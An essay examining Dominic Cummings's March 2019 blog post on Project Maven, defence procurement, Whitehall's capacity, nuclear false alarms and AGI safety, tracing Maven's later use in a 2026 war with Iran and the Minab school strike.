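# Dominic Cummings's 2019 blog posts on Project Maven, procurement, and nuclear and AGI safety

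## The March 2019 post and Project Maven

On 1 March 2019 the British political strategist Dominic Cummings published an essay of more than ten thousand words about artificial intelligence, war and the management of governments on his personal blog. In *On the referendum #31*, subtitled "Project Maven, procurement, lollapalooza results & nuclear/AGI safety", he argued that advanced AI is a matter of national security and that the British state is too badly run to handle it. He held no government post at the time, but less than five months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser. The essay is a rare case of someone publishing his views on AI risk shortly before gaining real influence over a state.

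Cummings worked at the Department for Education until 2014 as an adviser to the minister, Michael Gove. IPPR's *Dominic Cummings on the 'hollow men' of Westminster and Whitehall* presents a talk he gave about that experience and what he thought was wrong with the people who ran the country. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) notes that most of the public first heard of him later, when he directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum. His blog series "On the referendum" was named after that vote but covered many other subjects, and he told readers that number 31 was "not directly about Brexit at all".

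Cummings uses "Whitehall" to mean the central government departments and the senior civil servants who run them. Procurement is how a government buys goods, services and weapons from outside suppliers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Nobody had built it in 2019, and the experts Cummings cited disagreed by decades about when anyone would. The alignment problem is the problem of making sure that a very capable AI pursues the goals people want it to.

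The March 2019 post is a chain of linked topics more than a single argument. It starts with Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to apply commercial-grade AI to drone video, then covers the precision weapons of the 1970s, swarms of cheap armed drones, the security of nuclear arsenals, the management of the Manhattan Project, Chinese systems engineering, and the falling price of computation. It ends with AGI and the alignment problem. Much of the text is quotation, often several paragraphs at a time, with a few sentences of commentary around it. In the reading list at the end, Cummings recommends an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth, who has deep connections to AI, and describes himself as "extremely non-expert but interested".

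Cummings's thesis, which connects most of the chain, is that governments can usually get hold of a new technology well before they know how to use it. He argued that the constraint is "not the technology but management and operational ideas", which change slowly. If almost nobody in power studies how the best-run projects worked, anyone who does can get enormous results with very little. These are the "lollapalooza results" of the subtitle, a phrase he credits to the investor Warren Buffett.

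Cummings's first historical case is the tank. Everybody could see by the end of the First World War that tanks were possible, but for twenty years the British and French military bureaucracies failed to work out how to use them. German officers, rebuilding a shattered army, saw that a large gain in speed could decide a campaign, as it did in 1940. Cummings calls his own summary crude. His second case is "precision strike", the combination of long-range accurate weapons, sensors and computerised command that American researchers developed in the 1970s. According to Cummings, the Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov thought harder about what those inventions meant for war than the Pentagon did, although the Pentagon was funding them.

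The Ogarkov story is evidence both for and against the thesis. The Soviet Union had better operational ideas and, by Cummings's own account, had stolen much of the technology, but it still could not compete because it could not match American microelectronics. Cummings could answer that a planned economy that cannot make good chips is badly managed, but if every technical shortfall counts as bad management, the thesis no longer rules anything out.

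### How Maven worked in 2017

Project Maven is the new case and the one that concerns AI. Cummings took it from Allen (2017), a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that he quoted at great length.

The Pentagon had spent tens of billions of dollars on drones and their cameras, but nobody ever looked at most of the footage. A single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and a team of analysts working round the clock could analyze only a fraction of it. Much of their work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

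In late April 2017 Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, wrote a memo setting up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. It began with six people, none of them an expert in AI or computer science. Their first job was to find partners among AI specialists in companies and universities and among the military's drone-video analysts. Many of the AI specialists considered Pentagon contracts too slow and painful to bother with, so the team worked with a unit that the department had created to bring in commercial technology faster.

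Maven relied on deep learning, in which software learns to recognise objects from large numbers of labelled examples. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. It needed that many because the software had to cope with different altitudes, camera angles, resolutions and densities of objects. The Pentagon's existing computers were practically useless for training, so the team also built its own clusters of graphics processors.

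The team did not do these things one after another. While the labelling and the computing clusters were still unfinished, it used early versions of both to produce rough algorithms, gave those to analysts who knew the campaign against the jihadist group ISIS, and changed course when the analysts told it that something was wrong. In early December 2017 analysts began using the first algorithms on real drone missions. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives the same timeline: the memo in April, money from Congress within two months, and combat use in December after six months of work. (The celebrated six months therefore run from the funding. From the memo it was a little over seven.)

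In an ordinary defence purchase, by contrast, one organisation defines what the system must do, another develops the technology, and others produce and deploy it. Each finishes its part before handing over to the next, and the whole process takes years. Allen writes that software bought this way often performs poorly and is obsolete before anyone in the field receives it.

Cummings added about a paragraph of his own, arguing that speed and adaptability win conflicts and depend on unusual people, whom bureaucracies tend to exclude. For the Pentagon, he wrote, "overcoming its own bureaucracy was harder than overcoming enemy action". He found this entirely normal and said the same had been true of the referendum campaign, where he spent far more effort on internal problems than on David Cameron. He then quoted a line he attributes to the American air force colonel John Boyd: "People, ideas,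 machines — in that order!"

### What the article leaves out, and what Cummings cut

Allen admired Maven and called its success "frankly incredible". He gave its start date, delivery date, number of labelled images and price of about $70 million, but no figures for how often the software missed a vehicle or detected one that was not there, or for whether it improved any mission. He did not name the users whose "strong praise" he reported. He was also not a distant observer. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the article among its own commentary (CNAS 2017), and Jack Shanahan, the air force general who directed Maven, later became a senior fellow there. None of this makes Allen's account false, but it documents when the software was delivered rather than how well it worked.

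Shanahan was more measured about the software. In remarks relayed by IBTimes UK, he said that it was still in development, that it sometimes mischaracterised objects, which analysts then corrected, and that it encountered terrain unlike that in its training data. Early image recognition would be expected to have these problems, and analysts' corrections were central to the method. But because the error rates were missing, nobody outside the project could tell whether the software was already useful or only promising.

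Cummings cut some of the most useful qualifications. Before Maven existed, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to look for a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and "occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous". Drone video met these criteria, and Allen praised the department for choosing it because it avoided the harder ethical questions. The post omits both passages. It does keep Allen's warning that the same footage could help decide whom to attack, and his demand for systems that are reliably safe when lives depend on them. But someone who read only the post would not learn that the Pentagon had deliberately picked an easy first task. That choice may explain Maven's speed about as well as the team's structure does. The state of the technology may also explain it, since companies had already built image recognition that worked. Maven is decent evidence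 that a small team with a powerful sponsor can quickly adapt an existing commercial technique to a task where occasional failures are tolerable, but weak evidence about governments and new technology in general.

Cummings's quotation also omits Allen's sentence saying that technology companies were wary of national security work after the Edward Snowden leaks and the election of Donald Trump, a cut that looks worse in hindsight. The quotation resumes with the complaint about slow contracting, which makes paperwork seem like the whole obstacle. In 2018 more than four thousand Google employees signed a letter that opposed the company's part in Maven and opened by declaring that Google should not be in the business of war. Engineers resigned, and Google gave up the contract.

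All this happened the year before Cummings published, and he did not mention it, though he did quote Allen's judgement that getting the technology sector to take part was "itself a remarkable achievement". Google's exit showed how fragile that achievement was. Google left because the people whose skills the project needed objected to its purpose. Cummings's thesis does not account for this obstacle, which came from neither the machines nor the Pentagon's management. In his defence, the withdrawal did not stop Maven, and another company took the work.

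### From counting cars to choosing targets

That company was Palantir, a data-analysis firm, which spent the following years turning a tool for reading video into a system for planning attacks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery for the US government, also adopted Maven. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, says Maven's first major deployment came after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If that is right, Maven took more than four years to go from its December 2017 debut to large-scale use, and the six-month figure measures how fast it reached its first users, a much smaller achievement than changing how an army works.

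The Maven Smart System of 2026 combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. According to Air Force Times, it classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages in near real time, under a Palantir contract worth $1.3 billion. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes officers planning strikes by clicking and dragging, doing hours or days of work in minutes. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, scanned and summarised documents in the system.

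The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month.

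The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab was among the sites hit on the first day. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

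The accounts largely agree that the error began with an outdated American record of the building. The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it, but the record did not reflect the building's change of use. Just Security, summarising press reports of a preliminary military inquiry, attributes the strike to outdated target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency. People dispute how much AI had to do with the rest.

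Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed humans. They said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the military had compiled over decades, while AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving ones. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite photographs, as well as public information about the school that a simple internet search would have found. On this view, more AI might have saved the children. This argument is weakened by the fact that the image-comparison software that could have caught the change would have run only if a human reviewer had first noticed something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that check.

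According to a later *Los Angeles Times* report, summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the relevant systems did not share information. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had traced the strike to several causes, among them old intelligence, old satellite pictures and the military's dependence on AI to help pick targets. That finding traces back to a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's sources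 also blamed staffing cuts, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

O'Connor reports former officials as saying that the AI-supported systems used in the war largely did their tasks as programmed, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both statements are consistent with everything above, because a program that passes on a false record as designed has not malfunctioned, and a person who approves its recommendation in the time available has still made the decision. The public evidence is not enough to determine how to divide the blame, since most of it comes from unnamed officials and the Pentagon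 had not released its findings by late November.

### Whether speed was the right measure

Cummings's Maven example succeeds only if success is measured by speed of adoption, though he never wrote that it should be. In speed and volume, the Maven of 2026 did all that anyone had hoped for in 2017. Yet O'Connor reports that nine months into the war, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. In July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

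Part of the thesis holds up fairly well here. Unconnected databases and warnings that officials dismiss are failures of management, and Boyd's ordering of people before machines describes Minab better than most commentary on rogue AI does. Kevin Baker makes a similar point from the opposite political direction in a *Guardian* essay that Longreads (2026) excerpts. He argues that people chose to shorten the path from detecting something to destroying it, and that asking whether a chatbot picked the school distracts from that choice.

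Cummings thought good management would remove bureaucratic delays. He wrote that bureaucracies slow things down "for some good but mostly bad reasons", but he offered no way to tell the good reasons from the bad. Re-verifying a ten-year-old target file is slow and dull, and it looks like waste whenever the file turns out to be correct. An organisation that judges itself by how quickly it acts will be tempted to drop that step first.

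The 2017 method does not protect against this by itself. Maven's developers improved the software by listening to its users, which works for faults that users notice and care about. An analyst who sees a truck labelled as a bus can correct it the same day. But nobody at a targeting desk is alerted in the same way when the building on the screen has become a school, unless someone has the job of checking afterwards. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that this checking matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

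## Why Cummings thought Whitehall could not handle AGI

Cummings thought Project Maven worked because a small team escaped the Pentagon's normal procedures, and that the British state had nothing comparable and no wish to build it. At various points in the March 2019 post, he argued that a state dealing with AGI must recognise early what the technology means, run or at least supervise enormous technical projects, buy things quickly, and keep hold of the companies that matter. He thought Whitehall failed at all of these and had no incentive to improve, while China was studying how to do better.

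Cummings also concluded from the history of the tank that innovation is more likely when a new organisation gets the job, as in Germany's rebuilt army, where fewer established interests stood in the way. But he added that the Nazi regime went on to make very similar mistakes about air power.

The precision weapons of the 1970s are a weaker precedent than he suggests. Andrew Marshall's office inside the Pentagon studied Ogarkov's writings, and its conclusions influenced what the department did. American forces used some of the new technology in the 1991 Gulf War, about thirteen years after the early concepts. The bureaucracy was slow, but it did adopt the technology, partly by listening to people it already employed.

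### Groves, Schriever and Mueller

Cummings's positive examples come from "systems management", a set of methods for running very large technical projects. It grew out of the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, the 1950s missile programme under Bernard Schriever, and Apollo under George Mueller. Cummings complained that popular accounts of the atomic bomb concentrate on the physicists at Los Alamos, who did a fairly small part of the work. Groves, an engineer, built secret sites across America at great speed while many people doubted that a bomb was possible, and then coordinated the sites' work.

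Cummings had described the methods in more detail in 2017. Thingfinder's *Communication as the lifeblood of complex projects* (2017), a summary of that work, gives two of his principles. Everyone in a large organisation must understand as much as possible about its goals and plans, and the most important elements, including policy, management and communications, must fit into one overall approach. At NASA, Mueller replaced monthly updates with daily ones, displayed the data in a central control room, and cut the council at the top from fourteen people to four. He also replaced the cautious practice of testing one rocket stage at a time with all-up testing, in which complete rockets fly with every stage live.

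The three men may not have shared one method. Most workers at Groves's plants did not know they were making a bomb, which is the opposite of the first principle.

The missile story also changed between tellings. Infoproc's *Management by the Unusually Competent* (2017) quotes Cummings's earlier version, in which Schriever, then a fairly junior officer, heard the mathematician John von Neumann predict that by 1960 the United States could build a megaton hydrogen bomb weighing less than a ton. Schriever arranged to see him at Princeton on 8 May 1953. The March 2019 post instead places the missile project "in extreme panic post-Sputnik", but the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, more than four years after that meeting. The slip matters a little because the earlier version, in which an officer understood a technical forecast and acted on it before any crisis, is the better model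 for AGI.

### What happened to the lessons

According to Cummings, governments then "unlearned" all this. The Pentagon pushed Groves out because it found him too difficult, and NASA became an ordinary organisation again after Mueller left in 1969. Robert McNamara's Pentagon advisers dismantled the successful approach in the name of efficiency. When the Obama administration launched its health insurance scheme, the parts did not connect, and Cummings wrote that "all anyone had to do" was read Groves's book and phone a couple of technology executives. Remarks like this invite Green's (2020) objection, in *The departure of Dominic Cummings*, that Cummings wrongly thinks grand projects are easy for anyone with the right attitude. The objection is not quite fair, since he also called rational procurement "incredibly hard to solve".

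"Unlearned" is doubtful as a claim about knowledge. With Both Hands' *The Cold Equations* (2021) notes that anyone can now go to school for systems engineering, and that it is a moderately useful credential in the defence industry with no reputation for producing brilliant people. The methods became routine, but much of the freedom that Groves and Mueller had to use them disappeared. Cummings partly admits this when he marvels that the Manhattan Project did business on a handshake, and when he reports Mueller's view, late in life, that Apollo would be impossible under current procurement law except as a secret programme. If the law is the obstacle, a prime minister who studies Groves's memoir will mostly learn about methods he is not allowed to use.

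Cummings also picked his cases after they had succeeded. Testing whether a method works requires looking at projects that used it and failed, and he offers none. The Soviet Union, for example, launched its N1 moon rocket without ever firing the complete first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed. Cummings cites Bent Flyvbjerg's research on megaprojects, which found that most run late and over budget and that this has barely improved in decades. He treats it as more proof that nobody has learned from Groves, but it fits at least as well with such projects being very hard and his three heroes being exceptional, or lucky. Many of these projects are also commercial, so civil service incentives cannot fully explain the delays and overruns.

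One reader made a different objection in the comments, arguing that AGI was nothing like Manhattan or Apollo. Those were engineering projects whose underlying principles were known when they began, the reader said, so more people, properly organised, would have sped them up. Cummings replied at length, but only to the other half of the comment, which called von Neumann a monster for wanting to attack the Soviet Union first.

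The reader also argued that deep learning was a dead end because it needs ever more data. That claim now looks wrong. Developers have made great progress since 2019 by refining and enlarging deep learning systems, so building advanced AI has been more like an engineering project than the reader expected. The objection still applies to safety, because good management cannot make up for a principle that nobody has discovered, and Cummings himself wondered whether the alignment problem might prove harder than AGI.

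### Freedman's critique

Sam Freedman, who worked closely with Cummings between 2009 and 2013, thinks he is usually right about politics but wrong about how to reform a system. In *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong* (2022), Freedman argues that all of Cummings's favourite examples come from the American military or from single-party states such as Singapore and China. They tend to be long, highly technical programmes with little public scrutiny, in which politicians only approve the funding. None is a major social reform, which Freedman takes as a warning that what Cummings wants may be impossible in a British democracy.

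"All" is too strong, because Cummings also admires some companies, though companies do not face voters either. He admires Xerox PARC, the corporate laboratory behind much of personal computing, and on his Substack he called a book about Amazon "an anti-checklist for Westminster", because government does the opposite of what Amazon does well. In *People, Ideas, Machines XVI*, Cummings (2026) was looking to Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore for ways to rescue Britain, so the pattern Freedman noticed has lasted.

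How much this matters for AI depends on the task. A state laboratory that tests powerful models is a technical programme with expert staff, so Cummings's examples fit it reasonably well. Deciding how a country should cope if AI eliminates large numbers of jobs, as Cummings also predicts in the March 2019 post, is much closer to the social reforms missing from his list.

Freedman disagrees with Cummings more deeply about rules. At the Department for Education, Cummings wanted to free academies, which are state schools outside council control, from nearly all regulation so that great teachers could build their own groups of schools. One school leader replied that if the country had as many brilliant head teachers as this required, it would not need the reforms. Freedman says Cummings saw only how rules held back the best people, and missed that the rules were meant to restrain underperformers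 and people acting in bad faith.

### A quarter of a trillion pounds

Cummings wrote that the British state spends about £250 billion a year on procurement and contracting, while the parties fight elections over spending differences worth a tiny fraction of that. His figure was about right and, if anything, low. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted £284 billion for 2017–18. But this total covers the whole public sector, including councils and the health service, so Whitehall departments control only part of it.

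Cummings blamed the complexity and delay of government procurement on European Union law, which he said British officials had made worse. He said large companies with political connections profit from this, while few small firms can afford to bid. He also said officials do not suffer for failure, and recalled seeing the person in charge of a fiasco walk to the Underground at four in the afternoon while it was live on television. He quoted Jeremy Heywood, the former cabinet secretary, as saying that on digital work and project management the civil service had "nothing to learn from the private sector".

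Much of this is an angry participant's account, without figures for how contracts performed or how often officials lost their jobs. Cummings claimed, without giving a breakdown, that he could find savings of £350 million a week "in days". That is about £18 billion a year, or 7% of his own total.

Freedman's earlier PoliticsHome article, *Dominic Cummings wanted to rewire the British state*, offers another explanation for the government's reliance on big contractors. It says that governments of all parties spent five decades weakening local government and centralising services. Central government never gained the administrative capacity to run those services, so it hired companies such as Serco. Cummings himself has acknowledged this mismatch between responsibilities and capacity. If it is the main cause, punishing bad officials would do little to fix the problem. Freedman believes that Cummings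 was acting in good faith when he tried to override bureaucracy to buy protective equipment during the pandemic, but does not think a procurement system can assume good faith in everybody.

### The sale of DeepMind

Cummings cited DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, as proof that Whitehall could not see what it had. He wrote that Britain let it go for "trivial money" without anyone in power understanding its significance. He was right about the significance, but he did not say what the government should have done, and the answer is not obvious. The March 2019 post reproduces an estimate that one DeepMind system, AlphaGo Zero, probably cost about $10 million, and that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Google could pay for this. If DeepMind had stayed in British hands, the Treasury or private investors would have had to pay,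 and without their money it might have become unimportant.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 has since given ministers the power to block or put conditions on acquisitions that threaten national security, and AI is one of its 17 sensitive areas. A minister would probably now review a sale like DeepMind's, though he might well approve it. At a January 2026 hearing, recorded in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2026), Baroness Fall asked whether American investors were picking off British start-ups. Darren Jones, the minister who takes these decisions, replied that he had no concern about the scale or type of business under review and did not want to deter legitimate investment. But the committee warned in March that small firms were vulnerable to foreign buyers, partly because the government did not adequately signal to industry where it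 would spend.

### China and Qian Xuesen

Cummings thought China was the one state that had not forgotten the lessons. He drew on a *Science* article about Qian Xuesen, who studied at Caltech and became the godfather of China's nuclear and space programmes. In 1993 Qian described society as an "open complex giant system" whose millions of subsystems are people. He proposed to manage it by combining expert judgement and data in computer models with hundreds or thousands of parameters. Cadres at the Communist Party's central school must study systems engineering, and its practitioners have worked on dams, smart cities and the social credit system, which tracks citizens' behaviour. Cummings found it plausible that within 15 years China could gain an edge by outthinking the Pentagon in management and operations.

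Cummings's list of China's advantages ends with "proven systems management techniques". Yet he had just quoted Gu, a Chinese systems scientist, who said that hard systems engineering worked well for rockets but not for more complex social problems. Gu helped to devise a softer method, for which *Science* gives modest uses, such as calculating waiting times at large events. Cummings also quoted a scholar named Zhu, who thinks Chinese systems science has its "'scientific' leg long and the democratic leg short", but he didn't comment on either quotation. The post shows that Chinese leaders value systems science, but it contains no comparison showing that their projects go better because of it.

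### Seeing Rooms

Number 33 in the series, from June 2019, moves from organisations to the rooms where leaders make decisions. It compares ordinary cabinet rooms, such as those of summer 1914 and October 1962, with what Cummings called Seeing Rooms, where ministers would work with live data and interactive models. They could look inside a complex system, follow it through time, explore what might happen under different choices, and "argue with evidence".

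The idea came from the computer designer Bret Victor. *Seeing Spaces* (Victor and Hellman, 2014) presented it as a new kind of workshop for people who build things. An engineer can fit a robot with sensors and watch what it does, but the British cabinet in July 1914 could not have used sensors to learn what the Kaiser intended. A model of the crisis would have contained a guess about his intentions.

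City governments have already built rooms like this. Places Journal's *Mission Control* describes an operations centre in Rio de Janeiro that combines data from 30 agencies, and a room in Baltimore where department heads stand at a podium before a wall of screens. It is less clear whether such rooms improve decisions. *Evolution of design patterns in joint decision-making spaces* traces a century of war rooms and control rooms but leaves comparing their layouts to further studies. The Conversation's *Time to ditch Dominic Cummings' technocratic mechanical vision of government* objects that data offers no simple answers to complex problems, and that a powerful central hub makes it harder for MPs and regional leaders to question the system. The screens can also show a false record that looks as good as a true one, as happened with Minab.

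### The British state since 2019

Cummings wrote that MPs and officials were unfit to nurture AI "even if they had the vaguest idea what to do". The state was at least better than he expected at noticing the technology. In 2023 the government created a taskforce on the most advanced AI with £100 million and made Ian Hogarth, whose essay "AI nationalism" Cummings had recommended, its chair. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that autumn and the AI Security Institute in 2025. It hired technical staff from AI companies and tests their models. This was close to what Cummings had said Whitehall would resist, and Whitehall used his preferred method of giving the job to a new organisation.

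Ministers now discuss AGI too. In a written answer of 21 January, Narayan, a junior science minister, said that its possible development "must be taken seriously" and that the Institute's role is to build an evidence base so that the government can prepare (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a second answer, of 5 March, he allowed for "very rapid progress with transformative impacts" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Replying to a Lords question about national preparedness on 22 January, a minister began with computing infrastructure, start-ups and skills, and then turned to the Institute (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

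The Institute can gather evidence, but other parts of government have to act on it, and their record is worse. The committee's hearing took place on 26 January, five days after Narayan's first answer. Nobody mentioned AGI during the 21 numbered questions on national security strategy. Jones called the Institute the AI Safety Institute, a name it had dropped eleven months before. He said that much of the new digital spending was going on "old computers, basically", because the state had fallen so far behind the private sector. When Baroness Kidron asked how he defined sovereignty, given the government's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit, he said he did not think there was a written definition.

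Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser, asked what new capabilities would come from a pledge to spend 1.5% of GDP on security and resilience by 2027. Jones conceded that the government would meet the target with things it was already doing. This exchange is fairly close to what Cummings meant when he accused officials of running a "Potemkin process" so they could claim to have acted properly.

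In its March report, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found a gap between the government's commitments and its plans to deliver them, and could not tell which departments were responsible for what. In its reply, which the committee published in June, the government refused to define sovereign capability strictly. Ministers reasonably argued that any published list would date quickly and could reveal weaknesses to hostile states. They promised that the Defence Investment Plan would set out priorities instead, but the plan, already late in January, had still not appeared. Jones said it was delayed because officials were checking the whole defence budget line by line, including old commitments.

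Cummings also predicted that officials would keep Britain locked into the EU procurement system after Brexit. He was wrong about the law, because the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, replaced those rules with British ones. That does not prove that departments buy any faster. APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026), the record of a parliamentary group's evidence session, concludes, much as Cummings did in 2019, that Britain already has the innovation and that the question is whether the country can industrialise it fast enough.

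Cummings (2025) did not soften his explanation in *Heart of Power*, where he wrote that the old system "will sabotage execution of priorities consciously and unconsciously". The January hearing looks more like scattered responsibility than sabotage. The science department had declined to send a minister, arguing that each department should lead on the technology in its own area. Its secretary of state later agreed to appear, but the two sides could not find a date before the report came out. So when members asked about foreign disinformation and the cyber security bill, the ministers who did attend kept referring them to the science department, which was absent.

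## Lessons from nuclear history and the problem of AGI safety

Cummings thought governments had been as careless with nuclear weapons as with procurement, even though one nuclear mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people. In *On the referendum #31* he called that history "a very relevant and bad signal for AI safety". He supported this with a quick list of incidents, nearly all without names or dates.

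### Checking the incidents

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's National Security Adviser, once let his wife sleep because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces the account of Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, phoned at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles, then called back to say it had launched 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

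Sources disagree about the date of the false alarm Gates describes. The National Security Archive says it was 9 November 1979, when software simulating an attack got into the live warning display. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says it was 3 June 1980, when a computer chip failed. Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits the 1979 date, but the figure of 2,200 fits the 1980 date better, because the faulty chip was turning zeros into twos. He may have merged two alarms, as there were at least five in about eight months.

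Another false alarm shows how much depended on the people on duty. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo to Brzezinski, describes an incident in which a radar on the West Coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile towards the sea off Oregon. "Technically", Odom wrote, the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and the defence secretary into an emergency call. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, the false alarm left Odom wondering how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

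The bear incident also happened. Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* dates it to 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when a guard at a Minnesota air base shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* explains that faulty wiring then set off the wrong alarm at a Wisconsin base, where pilots ran to nuclear-armed jets and started their engines. The jets carried weapons designed to explode in the air, so a mistake would probably have caused a nuclear explosion over North America rather than an attack on the Soviet Union.

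The weapons left on an unattended plane were almost certainly the nuclear-tipped cruise missiles that the US Air Force moved by mistake from Minot to Barksdale in 2007.

Cummings named one source, a 2013 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. As he quotes it, the board found that the government was "not prepared to defend against" cyberattack, and warned that commanders could lose trust in their information and in their ability to control American forces. The words "including nuclear" are in square brackets, which normally mark an addition by the person quoting, so the quotation is better evidence of a risk to military networks in general than to nuclear command.

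### Launch on warning

Cummings wrote that American and Russian weapons remained on "launch on warning", which means that a country can fire its missiles when warned of an attack, before any warhead has landed. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, and a country that waits for proof of an attack may lose them. But launching on warning leaves little time to decide. Satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of missiles from the Soviet Union, but a launch from a submarine near the coast could cut that to a few minutes.

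The National Security Archive cites Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who argued that safeguards weakened once this option entered American war plans in the late 1970s, because it removed the need to confirm that an attack was real. Cummings called the posture a "hair trigger". Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings* disputes both that phrase and the claim that false alarms nearly caused a war. The phrase is misleading if it suggests that a warning fires the missiles by itself, because somebody still has to give the order.

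The records of June 1980 offer some support to each side. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructed the first alarm almost minute by minute. At 2:25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes bomber crews had orders to board and start their engines. NORAD, which collected the data from every sensor, reported that none had detected a launch. The screens cleared, then filled again. At one point the Pentagon's display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed.

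By then every command post believed that the data were false, but the Pentagon's duty officer still escalated the discussion to a Threat Assessment Conference, which involved more senior commanders, and an airborne command post took off over the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, after engineers had restored the computers to the same configuration to find the fault, the false alarm recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again.

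Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action. The record gives him some support, since the system stopped thousands of alarms below the top-level conference that brings in the president. Officers held 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year about possible missile launches, judged fewer than 100 of those events to be potential threats to North America, and had never convened the top-level conference. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these accidents, replied that the same fault might have ended worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip rather than the system's design.

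Podvig is sceptical for a different reason. The operators could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, but they still gave weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists required it. He asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown a sophisticated AI's assessment instead. A phone call to headquarters might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the program had reached its answer. This is a better, more precise version of Cummings's warning that AI would make crises "even faster, more confusing and more dangerous", because it identifies how the failure would happen.

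Cummings's strongest examples of luck in avoiding nuclear war involve two Soviet officers. One is Stanislav Petrov, the hero of *The quick-witted Russian who saved millions of lives*, who was on duty in September 1983 when his computer reported five American missiles. Petrov thought five were too few for a real attack and knew that the system was new, so he did not report the warning to his superiors, although the rules required it. They later reprimanded him over his paperwork. Cummings thinks that obeying the rules might have led, in under an hour, to a war that ruined most of the planet. But Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the warning and act on it.

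Vasily Arkhipov came closer to a launch. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), he was one of three officers who voted during the Cuban crisis on whether their submarine should fire its nuclear torpedo at the American navy. He voted no. Cummings calls it a fluke of rank that the commander needed Arkhipov's agreement. But requiring several people to agree is also a standard safeguard, and it worked here. "Luck" describes these two episodes fairly well, but it is too strong for June 1980, when several more people would have had to make the same mistake.

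### Payne's case against deterrence theory

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many Western politicians concluded that deterrence had worked and that they understood why. Cummings called this "completely false" in 2019 and referred readers to the American strategist Keith Payne. In 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Cummings set out Payne's argument in *'People, ideas, machines' II*.

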